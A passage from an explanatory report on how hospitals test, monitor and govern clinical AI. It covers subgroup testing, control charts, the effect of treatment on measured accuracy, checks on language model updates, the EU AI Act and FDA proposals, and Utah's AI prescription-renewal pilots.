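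This makes results from real medical images hard to judge. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found clusters of chest X-rays on which an AI was less than 60% accurate, although it was about 90% accurate on most clusters. Comparing patients by age, sex and other recorded facts revealed no group with accuracy that low. The researchers also found a cluster of 738 skin growths on which another AI was 5% accurate. Only 17 of the growths were malignant, so most of the errors must have been false alarms. The search groups images partly by the AI's own answers, so when cancer is this rare, the AI is bound to be wrong about most growths in a cluster it called malignant.

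A search that finds no groups on which the AI fails is only weak evidence that none exist. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that an AI's internal features often suppress the image irregularities that cause it to fail, so searches based on those features can miss these failures. A hospital should use these searches to choose extra groups to test, and then test the AI on new patients from those groups.

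### Changing one detail of a case

Researchers can test a language model without involving patients by giving it the paired cases described earlier, which differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the patient's income. They call these pairs counterfactual prompts.

The tester should run each version of a case several times, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Suppose changing "man" to "woman" changes the advice in 12% of cases, but repeating the identical case changes it in 9%. Only about three percentage points would then come from the patient's sex. Clinicians should judge whether the changed advice is worse without knowing which version it came from.

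The rate of changed answers doesn't measure the rate of harm to patients. A model can also pass this test and still fail real women, because they may describe a heart attack differently from men, and the test swaps only one word of the description.

### A silent test at the new hospital

A silent deployment can supply most of the data for these comparisons. The hospital should keep the software version fixed, run it on live records, log each output, and later compare the AI's answers and the clinicians' decisions with the reference standard. Using live records will also reveal practical faults, such as a blood test result that arrives too late for the AI to use.

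Poursoltan and colleagues recommend checking the AI's accuracy, calibration and results by group, and counting the alerts it would have sent. For a language model, reviewers can grade unseen drafts for errors and omissions. Reviewers should also check cases where the AI and staff disagree. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which nearly half the disagreements came from human error.

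The main limit is the time it takes to collect enough cases. Suppose a hospital has 20,000 suitable patients a year, and a tenth of them are in the group of interest. If the disease affects 5% of patients, the hospital would see 100 cases a year in that group, and collecting 139 cases would take about 17 months. At 1% prevalence, it would take seven years.

After testing, the hospital can recalibrate the AI, change its alert threshold, limit it to certain patients, test it further or postpone its use. The right choice depends on the fault. If the AI ranks a group's patients well but underestimates their risk, recalibration may be enough. If it cannot distinguish the group's sick patients from its healthy ones, changing the threshold will not help.

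Even a good result doesn't show how clinicians will react to the AI's output, so the hospital would need to check their final decisions for each group once they start to see it.

### What a dataset's documentation should include

A hospital can plan a shorter test if it knows which patients the developer has already studied. STANDING Together made 29 recommendations, 18 for people who compile health datasets and 11 for people who use them to build or test AI. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed.

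People who compile a dataset should document which groups are in it, which are missing and why. They should also explain who recorded attributes such as ethnicity, how many entries are "unknown" or "other", whether some groups have more missing data, and which labels are likely to be biased. A hospital that read this documentation for the program that predicted costs could have asked why the program used cost as a measure of illness.

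People who use the data should report the AI's performance for each group they named in advance, with margins of error, and then look for gaps in other groups. If they have no data on a group, they should explain that. They should also disclose any method they used to change performance between groups, though Alderman and colleagues don't endorse such methods.

The recommendations are voluntary unless a regulator or funder adopts them, and they are based on expert agreement, which doesn't show that following them prevents harm. The recommendation on reporting results by group includes margins of error but no minimum number of patients. A developer could follow it by reporting that an AI found 27 of 30 cases in a group, a sensitivity of 90% with a range from about 74% to 97%. The range is useful to the hospital because it shows that the AI might miss a quarter of that group's cases.

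### When a group is too small to test

If the hospital cannot gather enough cases to test the AI on a group, it can restrict the AI to other patients. This makes sense when the group already gets good care from clinicians and the AI might mislead those clinicians even if it only gives advice. But the restriction can keep the group untested indefinitely, because nobody collects results from those patients, so the hospital should set a date to reconsider it.

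The hospital can instead defer those patients to a clinician, who makes the decision while the AI still runs. If the hospital stores the AI's answers for these patients but hides them from the clinician, this becomes a silent deployment for one group.

The hospital can also collect data under supervision. Clinicians see the AI's output but make every decision themselves, and they follow up both the patients it clears and those it flags. This option is the most useful where the group has little access to specialists, because patients may benefit from the AI's advice while the hospital gathers evidence. It is also the riskiest of the three, because clinicians may accept wrong answers, and nobody yet knows how often the AI is wrong for this group.

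Hospitals could shorten the wait by pooling their cases. A hospital that sees seven cases a year in a group would need about 20 years to reach 139, but 20 such hospitals could reach it in one year, provided they use the same version of the software and agree on the reference standard. They should still compare their results before combining them, because averaging could hide a failure at one hospital.

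## How to monitor performance after deployment

Testing before deployment covers one version of an AI and one set of patients, and both can change. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a Covid-19 diagnostic AI whose ranking accuracy was about 70% over its first 19 weeks of use but ranged from 66% to 74% in different parts of that period. Someone looking at only one part could have concluded that the AI was improving or failing. A hospital therefore needs to decide in advance which figures to watch, how big a change should prompt action, and what that action should be.

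### What a hospital can see at once

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes detecting a change in the patients or their data from detecting a drop in the AI's accuracy. A hospital can detect a change in patients or data within hours, but detecting a drop in accuracy requires confirmed outcomes. If the AI predicts death within six months, those outcomes take at least six months to confirm.

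| Signal | What a change may mean | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data (immediate) | A laboratory has renamed a test, or a connection has failed | Whether the AI's answers have got worse |
| Inputs, such as patients' ages or image quality (immediate) | The hospital has a new scanner or different patients | Whether the AI can cope with them |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients flagged (immediate) | More patients are ill, or the AI has a fault | Which of the two has happened |
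| Override rate (immediate) | The AI, the clinicians or the cases have changed | Whether the overrides are right |
| Sensitivity (delayed) | The AI misses more cases, or the hospital has got better at finding its misses | Why the AI misses them |
| Calibration (delayed) | Predicted risks are now too high or too low, or treatment has changed the outcomes | Whether the AI still ranks patients correctly |

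Immediate signals produce many false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes a method that measures how far each new image is from the average training image and flags those more than three standard deviations from the usual distance. If the distances follow a bell curve, that rule flags about three ordinary images in a thousand.

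*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that immediate signals can also stay steady while the AI gets worse. For example, an AI could keep flagging 10% of patients every month but increasingly flag the wrong ones.

### When clinicians override the AI less often

A falling override rate may mean that the AI has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations at two large National Health Service trusts in Britain. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the findings of commercial chest X-ray software, reviewing 18 past X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust and rose at the other.

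The suppliers did not update the software during the study, so a better AI cannot explain the rise. Luis and colleagues suggest that growing automation bias may explain it, but the readers may also have been learning how the tool worked. The study did not measure the AI's accuracy, so it cannot show whether the extra acceptances were mistakes.

A blinded second reading of a random sample of accepted cases could settle this, but it is slow when errors are rare. The hospital would need about 1,500 cases from before the change and 1,500 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate among accepted outputs from 3% to 5%.

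Planting known errors in practice cases is a quicker way to check whether clinicians are catching fewer errors. If the share they catch fell from 60% to 40%, about 100 planted errors in each period would be enough to detect the drop. Clinicians may be more careful if they know they are being tested, so the hospital should mix the planted cases into ordinary work and correct the errors before they can affect anyone's care.

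An autonomous AI has no override rate to monitor because no clinician reviews each of its outputs. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that removing radiologists also ends the audits that compare their readings. It suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the AI classifies as normal.

### A control chart, step by step

Once outcomes start to arrive, a hospital needs to tell a real decline in performance from a run of bad luck. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories use to monitor production lines, does this by keeping a running score.

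For example, a hospital could keep a running score to detect whether an AI that normally misses 10% of cases has started missing 20%. The score starts at zero. Each confirmed case that the AI missed adds 6 points, and each one it caught subtracts 1, but the score never falls below zero. The hospital investigates when the score reaches 20.

| Confirmed case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
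| AI's result | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Score | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 21 |

At a 10% miss rate, the score tends to fall by 0.3 points per case, so it keeps returning to zero. At 20%, it tends to rise by 0.4 points per case and eventually crosses the limit. The score stops at zero because a long good record could otherwise push it so low that it would hide a new fault.

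Raising the limit reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real problems. The table shows averages, with times for a group that has five confirmed cases a month.

| Limit | Time between false alarms if the AI still misses 10% | Time to an alarm after the AI starts missing 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 247 cases (about 4 years) | 37 cases (about 7 months) |
| 30 | 923 cases (about 15 years) | 61 cases (about 12 months) |

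A fixed test needs 196 cases to tell 90% sensitivity from 80%, and the same group would take over three years to supply them. The chart is usually faster because it can stop as soon as there is enough evidence, and because it allows some false alarms. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate and does not prove that the AI has failed.

A hospital that monitors more groups will get more false alarms. With ten groups of this size and a limit of 20, it would get a false alarm about every five months.

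A hospital can also misjudge the AI because some outcomes take longer to appear than others. A biopsy may confirm within days a cancer that the AI caught, while a cancer it missed may not come to light for a year. If the hospital counts each case as soon as it learns the outcome, the AI will at first look better than it is. The hospital should instead wait a fixed time after each AI reading before counting the case, long enough for most misses to appear.

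### How treatment hides accuracy

When an alert works, it changes the outcomes the hospital uses to judge it. Suppose an AI flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Clinicians respond to the alerts and prevent deterioration in 30 of those 60. Another 20 patients deteriorate without an alert.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | After clinicians act |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
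| Apparent positive predictive value | 60% | 30% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60 of 80 (75%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

The alert now appears to be right only 30% of the time, but a hospital that switched it off for that reason would lose the 30 patients the alert helps save. Retraining the AI on these outcomes could also do harm, because it would learn to classify patients like those 30 as not in danger.

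Treatment can also hide a real decline. If only 40 of the next 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated without treatment, and overworked clinicians prevented this in just 10 of them, the alert would again look right 30% of the time. A control chart of its predictive value would stay flat while both the AI and the response to it got worse.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulates this problem with an AI that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians could respond by booking an early follow-up appointment. A monitoring chart that ignored the effect of those appointments was the fastest to detect some faults and among the slowest to detect others.

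### Watching patients who were not treated

One remedy is to judge the AI only on patients who did not get the extra treatment, since the alert did not change their outcomes. These patients are usually healthier, because clinicians treat those who look ill. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that the method can still work if that difference stays constant. For example, untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% might deteriorate only 12% of the time because clinicians spot and treat the sickest ones. If the figure later rises to 18%, the hospital has reason to suspect a problem with the AI, even though 18% is closer to the prediction.

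The researchers applied this method to real records from an AI that predicts nausea after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic. A version of the AI that kept retraining on new patients stayed well calibrated.

The method is weakest when clinicians trust the AI most. If they treat nearly everyone above 50% predicted risk, few high-risk patients remain untreated, so the chart is slow to show a fault that mainly affects high-risk patients. The method can also fail if clinicians change how they choose whom to treat just as the AI gets worse, which could happen if they notice the decline before it shows on the chart.

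A hospital can instead model treatment decisions. If clinicians leave one in five patients of a certain kind untreated, each untreated patient of that kind counts as five. This requires records of everything that influenced both the clinicians' choice and the outcome. It fails for any kind of patient they always treat.

Feng and colleagues found another approach more powerful in their simulations. Their AI estimated two risks for each patient, one with a follow-up appointment and one without. They used the chart to check whether the estimated risk for the option the patient actually received was too extreme. This avoids the weighting, but it still assumes that clinicians had no unrecorded reason for their choice.

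### Withholding alerts

Randomly withholding some alerts avoids that assumption, because chance decides which flagged patients go without one. The AI still calculates these patients' risk, and clinicians give them ordinary care. The hospital can then measure how often flagged patients deteriorate without an alert, and whether the alert helps.

Withholding alerts can be hard to justify. To measure the 60% in the example to within ten percentage points, the hospital would have to withhold about 92 alerts. Roughly 55 of those patients would deteriorate if nobody noticed the danger, and alerts would have saved about half of them. Clinicians would notice the danger in some cases without an alert, which reduces the harm, but the hospital cannot know in advance how many.

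Withholding alerts is easier to defend when nobody knows whether they help than when good evidence shows that they prevent serious harm. An ethics committee should approve the plan and set a rule for stopping early. The hospital could also withhold alerts only for patients just above the alert threshold, who probably have the least to lose, but it would then learn little about those at highest risk.

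Switching the alerts off for everyone for a month is simpler, but a winter month without alerts is a poor comparison for a spring month with them. If the AI is new, Poursoltan and colleagues suggest comparing wards that get it earlier with wards that get it later, so that nobody loses an alert they already had. They also suggest comparing patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who are almost as ill but get no alert. Both comparisons show whether the alert helps, which matters more to patients than its accuracy.

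Randomising treatment is not always worthwhile, even where it is ethical. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, it detected some faults sooner and others later. A hospital might first check whether its AI changes outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a yes-or-no test that involves intervening on a set number of cases, which a hospital could repeat as its practice changes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method meant to distinguish changes caused by the AI from changes with other causes.

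### Language models

In 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Of these, 85% used a product from an outside developer other than their records supplier, so many depend on companies that can change the underlying model. The comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5 showed that a newer model is not always better.

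A hospital can check each update on a fixed set of past cases with known answers. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the patients cannot explain a drop in the score. If, out of 500 cases, the new version gets 30 wrong that the old one got right, and 12 right that the old one got wrong, its accuracy is about four percentage points lower. Chance would rarely produce so uneven a split. The supplier should not see the cases, or it could tune the model to them. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates and let the hospital keep the old version while it tests the new one.

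A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the hospital should also run the fixed cases several times on the old version to measure how much its score changes without an update.

Fixed test cases will not show how the model handles new kinds of question, so somebody has to review a sample of real answers. The sample should cover each type of task. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a voice-based system that completed 94% of its questions about patients' daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about their treatment. A random sample made up mostly of questions about daily activities would make the system look reliable.

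Physicians often disagree about AI answers, so a small rise in the failure rate may only mean that a stricter doctor reviewed the answers that month. Including some already reviewed answers in each new batch would show whether the grading had changed.

Using another AI model as the reviewer is cheaper but can be much less reliable. If 200 of 10,000 answers were unsafe, a reviewer that missed unsafe answers as often as the models that checked the paediatric advice system would flag at most 22 of them. Other AI reviewers may do better on other tasks. A hospital can use one to choose which answers clinicians check first, but clinicians also need to check a random sample of the answers it passes. If the supplier updates the AI reviewer, the number of flagged answers may change even when the system under review has not.

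### Pooling results across hospitals

If twenty hospitals with five confirmed cases a month each pooled their results in a registry, they would reach 196 cases within two months. They could also use the higher limit on the control chart, because 61 cases would take them about 18 days and false alarms would come about nine months apart.

The registry should also keep a separate chart for each hospital. If the AI's miss rate doubled from 10% to 20% at one of the twenty, the overall rate would rise only to 10.5%.

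Hospitals do not have to share patients' records to monitor AI performance. In Luis and colleagues' system, each trust analysed its own X-rays and shared only summary figures. The study was a simulation with past images, and several of its authors work for the company that makes the platform. Evidence can also be lost easily. The platform kept raw data for 30 days, and the team extracted one trust's data too late, so it could report on inputs and AI outputs only for the other trust.

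No common standard yet exists for what such a registry should collect. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked hospitals and companies which measures they use, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance falls. The comment period closed in December 2025, and the FDA stated that the document was not guidance. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* mentions the US mammography quality programme, which regularly reviews clinics' equipment, staff and images, as a possible model.

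Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI evaluated or monitored it after deployment, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. For bias, the figures were 74% and 57%. The survey had separate questions on monitoring and bias, so it does not show how many hospitals keep checking results by patient group. A hospital that tested for bias only once, before launch, could answer yes to both. About half the hospitals surveyed replied, and those that monitor their AI may have been more willing to reply.

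### When to investigate, restrict or suspend

Monitoring protects patients only if somebody acts on the signals it produces. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends choosing between review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal according to the risk, but a hospital also needs to know which signal should lead to which response.

Fixed numerical triggers leave little to argue about, but chance alone can set them off. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives the example of an alert whenever accuracy differs between groups by more than ten percentage points, a gap that chance can easily produce in small groups. *AEGIS*, a monitoring system that its developers demonstrated on public sepsis data, rejects an AI version whose sensitivity is below 65% and has a threshold for clinical review at 66%. Even with 1,000 sepsis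 cases, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so chance could determine which of the two responses follows.

A better rule takes into account how strong the evidence is and how much harm waiting would cause. A hospital could adapt the following version.

| Signal | First action | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data or unusual inputs rise suddenly | Investigate the same day, and send affected patients to clinicians | Lift the restriction once the data are sound again |
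| The share flagged or the override rate crosses its limit | Investigate by having clinicians read a random sample without the AI's answer | Fix the AI or change how clinicians review it, depending on whose errors have increased |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Return to the old version, or suspend the AI if that is impossible | Resume after the new version passes the fixed cases |
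| The error chart crosses its limit for one group | Restrict the AI to other patients while it runs silently for this group | Lift the restriction if new cases meet the original standard |
| The error chart crosses its limit for all patients | Investigate at once, with extra checks on the patients at greatest risk | Suspend the AI if it now does worse than the care that would replace it |
| The AI causes serious harm that could soon happen again | Suspend the AI immediately | Resume only after finding and fixing the cause |

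The rule restricts the AI for a group before anyone has proved that it is failing. If the miss rate had doubled and the hospital waited for 196 cases before acting, the AI would miss about 20 more people than expected. A false alarm would mainly take up clinicians' time, provided they are at least as good with those patients as the AI normally is. If they are not, extra tests for the group would be a safer first step than removing the AI.

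A hospital deciding whether to suspend an AI should also compare it with the clinicians who would take over. If the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% but the available clinicians find only 75% of cases, switching it off would mean missing five more cases in every hundred. The hospital should keep using the AI while looking for the fault, unless false alarms or other harms outweigh that benefit. It therefore needs up-to-date figures for its clinicians as well as for the AI.

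## Who may grant autonomy and who is liable

A hospital can suspend an AI it has bought, but it usually cannot decide by itself that the AI may treat patients without a doctor. In the US, the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software, while the states decide who may practise medicine. An AI that renews prescriptions could fall under either authority, so its developer may not know whose permission to seek. If a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide who is liable.

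### Software that escapes FDA review

A 2016 US statute exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, must not analyse medical images, and must let the professional review the basis for its advice so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. The FDA's January 2026 guidance keeps this last condition, according to Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles. A program that recommends a blood thinner and shows the guideline and test results behind its advice could therefore be exempt, but one that finds a blood clot on a scan could not, because it analyses a medical image.

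The exemption depends on what a doctor can do with the software and requires no evidence of how doctors actually use it. Written explanations can make physicians more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, so software could meet the condition even if its users rarely catch its mistakes. The rule makes more sense for simple tools. Reading a guideline on a screen is much like looking it up in a book, and requiring a trial of every such tool would cost a lot for little benefit.

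### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places more of the burden on developers. Article 14 requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
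- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

An AI medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 26, quoted in *The EU AI Act*, requires a hospital that uses a high-risk device to assign oversight of it to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

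Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve every output, so a hospital might comply by having people watch an autonomous system's results and step in when something looks wrong. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A regulator could read the word "effectively" as requiring evidence that they catch some, which would answer Green's objection to untested oversight. But a regulator could also accept a stop button and a training course as sufficient, even though the physicians in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training still did worse when the AI's advice was flawed.

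These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July postponed them. AI in medical devices now has to comply by 2 August 2028, and emergency triage systems, which the Act lists separately, by 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Hospitals may need the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU survey felt ready for the Act.

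### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and it doesn't change what developers must do today (National Law Review, 2026). But Rick Abramson, the head of the FDA's digital health centre, told the news outlet STAT that the agency is working towards formal guidance.

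The paper proposes judging a device's risk on two axes, as Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. One is how independently the device acts, from giving information to taking action alone. The other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The invented examples below show how the axes combine.

| | Limited harm if wrong | Severe harm if wrong |
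|---|---|---|
| Gives information | Explains how to use a skin cream | Lists possible causes of chest pain |
| Recommends an action | Suggests a different moisturiser | Tells someone with chest pain to stay at home |
| Acts alone | Renews a mild skin cream | Changes an insulin dose |

Testing this kind of device is hard because nobody can try every question a patient might ask. The FDA therefore suggests a competency assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. The developer would first benchmark the device's clinical knowledge, safety, communication and ability to cope with new situations, then confirm the results in real or realistic clinical conditions. A low-risk device might be tested on past patients' data or run without its output being used in care, while a riskier one might need a randomised trial.

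The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers could repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, and clinicians could review samples of real conversations. This would help because many devices run on another company's language model, and tests before launch can't detect the effects of changes that company makes later.

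The exchange is less attractive for small groups of patients. In the earlier control chart example, a group with five confirmed cases a month would wait about seven months, on average, for an alarm after the AI's miss rate doubled. If the FDA accepts less evidence about such a group before launch, those patients bear most of the risk while the evidence comes in.

Hundreds of patients, providers and companies sent comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers and health systems among other businesses, supports the two axes but objects to much of the detail. It argues that the FDA gives no clear criteria for placing a device on either axis, so two companies could describe similar products differently. It also fears that a small difference in description could greatly change how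 a device is regulated.

The Chamber also objects to the idea of competency. It wants the FDA to test defined tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising when to call for help, without implying that a device has general, human-like competence. The evidence on AMIE and similar systems supports testing by task, since an AI can write a good list of diagnoses but a poor plan. But patients will also ask a chatbot about things outside the tested tasks, so the FDA would still need to know how the device responds.

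The FDA also asked whether devices that advise patients are riskier than those that advise professionals. The Chamber thinks a device should not count as riskier merely because its user is a patient. It says risk should depend on whether adequate safeguards, such as a qualified reviewer, stand between the output and a clinical decision. The test is sensible, but many patient-facing devices would fail it because a patient at home at night has no such reviewer.

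### A pilot that collects the evidence later

The FDA is already trying a version of this exchange in a pilot called TEMPO, for digital devices that help people with chronic conditions. Manufacturers in the pilot can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect data on how patients do. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* reports that the FDA plans to admit up to 40 manufacturers. Their devices must pose no serious risk and be intended for clinician-supervised treatment. Providers must tell patients about the pilot and get their consent.

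Four companies had joined TEMPO, the FDA's digital device pilot, by 21 August 2026, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). One of them, Cadence Solutions, has software that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs. Another, Limbic, is developing a voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to people with depression or anxiety. The FDA states that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for these uses. Joining TEMPO is therefore not approval, and does not make a device autonomous.

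### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Utah has gone further than the FDA by planning for an AI to act without a doctor. In 2024, its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive state rules so companies can test AI. The office signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025 and announced it on 6 January 2026, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Dinsmore & Shohl's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (2026) lists exceptions to the state's rules on licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and prescribing by telehealth.

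A patient pays $4 and confirms their identity and that they are in Utah. A chatbot asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines and whether the patient takes the drug as directed. It also checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a patient's treatment. Patients must still see a physician regularly, and they or their pharmacists can ask for a human review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases.

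| Phase | What the AI does | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommends a renewal | Approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | Issues the renewal | Review every renewal soon afterwards |
| 3 | Issues the renewal | Check a random sample |

Dinsmore & Shohl put the final sample at about 10%. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class before full automation. Reviewing 250 is enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, doctors would have a 78% chance of seeing none. In its own account of the phases, the state gives no number and requires only that the AI show consistent safety before moving on.

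### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of it only after it launched. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to urge strong safeguards and physician oversight.

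The state refused to suspend the pilot. It replied that doctors were reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the board's role is advisory. But doctors review every renewal only in Phase 1, and the pilot is meant to move beyond that phase. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in July that a panel of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the program.

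The board's clinical argument is harder to judge, because a busy doctor may also renew a prescription without much reassessment. The right comparison is with how renewals normally happen. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes that comparison when weighing whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's health record. The case for requiring this is strong, because a chatbot that relies on the patient's account would miss a worrying blood test the patient has forgotten.

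### What 91% agreement leaves open

The state has published results from the first five months. The AI advised renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed in 91% of those, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed 28% of cases to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. These rates give the following counts per 1,000 requests.

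| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI advised renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| AI passed the case on (280) | 193 | 87 |

If the 87 cases the AI passed on too cautiously could have been renewed, physicians would have approved about 742 of the 1,000 requests. A program that renewed everything would therefore have agreed with physicians 74% of the time, which makes the AI's 91% less impressive than it sounds.

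The 65 disputed renewals matter most for autonomy. If the AI performed the same way in Phase 3, all 65 would go to a pharmacy without the information a physician wanted. A 10% sample would include six or seven of them. The state says the disagreements it has analysed posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk, so most of these patients would probably not be harmed.

The physicians' agreement with the AI doesn't prove that its recommendations were accurate, because they judged them from information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a drug and the chatbot failed to find out, the AI and the physician could both approve a dangerous combination. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. A State of Utah presentation reports that reviewers agreed with the AI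 as often as they agreed with one another, which suggests that some of the disagreements with the AI were ordinary differences of opinion.

The figures also don't measure patients' health. After about three months, Doctronic and the public had reported no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but the office had no robust evidence of benefit. To find out whether the AI helps, the state would need to compare patients who used it with similar people who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way, and count how many in each group ran out of medicine, had side effects or went to hospital. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

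### From renewals to first prescriptions

KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions, with better access to health records and a formula for deciding which drugs are too risky to include. Expect Fitness will use AI to help a small number of remote physical therapists treat more women after childbirth. Nolla Health will use AI to treat mild and moderate acne. Outside evaluators will check the programs, a step the state presents as a lesson from Doctronic's pilot.

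Nolla's AI can write a patient's first prescription for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). This is a bigger step than renewing a prescription, because the AI has to make the diagnosis instead of relying on one a clinician has already made. Utah's AI director, Zach Boyd, points out that acne is common and comparatively low-risk. But some skin-disease algorithms have done much worse on dark skin, so the evaluators should report Nolla's results by skin tone.

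Utah has approved health AI pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, also signed agreements to test AI tools, though the university's innovation chief spoke of keeping a human in the loop. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists another pilot, from Legion.

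Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Doctronic regards its AI as practising medicine, which the states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. So for now, a state office has in effect decided a question that the federal government might also have claimed.

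### Should an AI need a licence?

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something non-human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but argues that as AI tools come to work like clinicians, medicine needs common standards, as it has for doctors, for deciding when they are ready to practise. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

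A licence could specify which conditions and drugs an AI may handle, require a period of supervised practice, and give a board the power to suspend the licence. Requiring one would also have prevented what happened in Utah, where an AI began prescribing before the people who license doctors knew about it.

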